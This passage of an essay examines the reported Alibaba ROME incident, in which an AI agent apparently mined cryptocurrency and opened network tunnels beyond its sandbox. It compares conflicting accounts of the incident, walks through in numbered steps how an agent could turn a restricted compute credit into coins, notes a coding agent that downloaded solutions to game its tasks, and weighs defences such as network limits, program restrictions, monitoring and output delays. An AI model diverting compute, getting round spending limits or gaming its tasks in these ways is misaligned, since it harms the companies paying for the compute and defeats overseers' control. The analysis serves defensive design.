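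A commenter in the same discussion quoted a later statement on the social network X and attributed it to Alibaba. According to the statement, the model was auditing a server with abnormal processor use when it decided to "simulate" a miner to create a suspicious program. The statement added that monitoring caught this immediately and that nothing outside an isolated sandbox was affected. *Let It Flow* reports that the violations recurred over several runs and that the activity went "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox", which is difficult to reconcile with the statement. The two accounts might describe different episodes. If the statement covers the whole incident, the agent may never have mined anything of value.

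### What the agent earned

The team did not name the cryptocurrency or report how many processors the agent used, for how long, or what the lost time cost. Its account mentions no coins or wallet, and it is unclear whether the firewall blocked the mining traffic or only reported it. There is therefore no evidence that the agent obtained or spent any money.

If an agent was mining for itself and created the secret key to its coins inside a sandbox, it would have lost access to the coins when the sandbox closed, unless it had saved the key elsewhere. If a malicious package did the mining, the coins would have gone to whoever wrote the package. The wallet's address would therefore help show who the mining was for, especially if it had turned up in other attacks.

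Nobody appears to have replicated the incident, and later coverage mostly repeats the original account. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 200 documents, which found no evidence that agents using Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. Stan's summary of that review, *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (2026), nevertheless states that ROME mined until security systems stopped it. The OECD incident database's entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, is even less useful, because its AI-generated justification cites a lawsuit over a chatbot and the dangers of AI toys. *RSIGym* (2026) quantifies a much smaller case, in which a research agent spent about 6 cents outside its budget before the researchers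 stopped it.

### Why restricting the credit does not prevent mining

Even if the agent earned nothing, mining shows how an agent could turn restricted computing power into ordinary money. Many cryptocurrencies give new coins to the first miner to solve a puzzle. Miners try enormous quantities of numbers until one, combined with a batch of recent transactions, produces a suitable hash. Anyone with a processor can take part, and the network does not check who owns it.

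Suppose a company gives its repair agent a credit for 100 hours on an H100, worth $280 at the March 2026 price. The credit is non-transferable, pays only for time on that chip, and cannot be refunded. The agent could still convert it:

1. It redeems the credit for processor time, as the rules allow.
2. It runs a mining program instead of testing the repair.
3. The cryptocurrency network sends coins to an address the agent has chosen.
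4. The agent sells the coins for dollars.

Every limit on the credit held. Nobody else used it, it paid only for time on the H100, and the provider gave no refund. The buyer of the coins did not need the credit, just as the Munich cafés that bought coffee from Moosburg had no use for camp notes. A chip that ran only on credits could still have been used to produce the coins.

Mining would probably return only a small fraction of what the compute cost. Anyone can mine, and miners with cheap electricity and specialised machines can keep operating on very small earnings, so competition keeps the returns low. Suppose mining on the H100 earns 10 cents an hour, while the company pays $2.80 an hour to rent the chip. In 100 hours, the agent would turn $280 of the company's money into $10, or less than 4 cents on the dollar. In the earlier example, the outsider paid $25 for the use of credits that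 had cost $40, or more than 60 cents on the dollar. Mining pays far less than resale, but the agent can do it without finding anyone willing to break the provider's rules.

At the same price, $10 would rent an H100 for less than four hours, so an agent that wanted computing power would do much better to use the 100 hours it already had. Mining makes sense only if the agent wants something else, such as money it can keep after losing access to the chip. This is a reason to doubt that ROME mined to get more computing power.

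Human intruders have also mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers for years. ITPro's *Alibaba ECS instances targeted in new cryptojacking campaign* describes criminals who broke into Alibaba Cloud servers and mined the cryptocurrency Monero. They didn't pay for the processors either, so even a small return was profit.

An agent could also use a processor for things other than mining. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) gives the example of a graphics processor that a project's maintainer uses to test official code. An outsider might persuade the agent to train a personal model on it. This could be worth much more than the mined coins, though the agent would have to find the outsider first. In either case the processor is doing what it was built for, and only the purpose of the work is wrong.

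### Narrow services are harder to convert

Suppose the company instead gives an agent $280 of credit for calls to a translation model. The agent supplies only the text, and the provider chooses the program that runs on its processors, so the agent can't mine cryptocurrency however much credit it has.

| What the credit buys | What the agent can choose | Ways to make money |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a graphics processor | The program and the data | Mine cryptocurrency, or run almost any job for a customer |
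| Calls to a coding model | The request | Sell programs or answers to a customer |
| Calls to a translation model | The text to translate | Sell translations to a customer |

An agent could still sell translations if it could communicate with customers, but few would pay more than the official price. A company could make such sales harder by letting the agent translate only the company's own documents.

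The translation service has to be limited to translation. If the provider has only told a general chat model to translate whatever it receives, an agent may be able to get it to do other work, such as writing a mining program. The agent would still need a processor to run that program.

An agent often can't do its job with narrow services alone. The repair agent has to run the software it has repaired, so it needs a processor that can run programs of its choice. A company can at least give it a small one. Most repairs can be tested without a graphics processor, and an agent that diverted one of OpenAI's 3-cent containers would gain very little. It should also be possible to keep graphics processors out of the agent's reach during training, because the model runs on them but most of the programs it writes don't need them. The Alibaba team did not explain how an agent working in a sandbox had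 gained the use of processors meant for training.

### Limits on programs, networks and outputs

If an agent needs a powerful processor, cutting off its network access is probably the best protection against mining. A miner has to receive each new puzzle and send back its answers, so without a connection it can waste processor time but can't earn anything. Alibaba Cloud advises customers with infected servers to block access to the mining pool, a service through which miners combine their work and share the earnings. Blocking works only for pools somebody has identified. Allowing access only to a short list of addresses is stricter, but may prevent the agent from downloading a software library or looking up an error message.

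This might not have hindered ROME's training much. The tasks came packaged with the software and tests they needed, and the team had already removed tasks that depended on unreliable outside services.

A company can also restrict which programs an agent may run. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a coding agent that found reference solutions in a project's history or downloaded them from the internet instead of solving the tasks. The researchers disabled Git, the program that records changes to software, and hid the project's history. These and other measures left the agent with only the problem statement and local information. But an agent repairing real software often needs that history to find the change that caused a fault. Banning known mining programs would interfere less with legitimate work, but a coding agent could write its own mining program.

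Monitoring interferes less with the agent's work. Alibaba Cloud recommends looking for unknown programs that use a lot of processor time for long periods, and for suspicious network connections. Heavy processor use is a good warning sign on an office server that is normally idle at night, but a weaker one on a training cluster, where the processors are usually busy. The Alibaba team's first warning came from network traffic.

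Checking what the agent produces is harder, because a mining answer is only a few bytes long and easy to hide. A delay might work better than inspection. Bitcoin's puzzle changes about every ten minutes, so if the company held all of the agent's output for an hour, any mining answers would be worthless when released. The repaired software would arrive an hour late, which many customers could accept. A delay would not stop the agent from selling a program or a trained model, since either would be worth almost as much an hour later.
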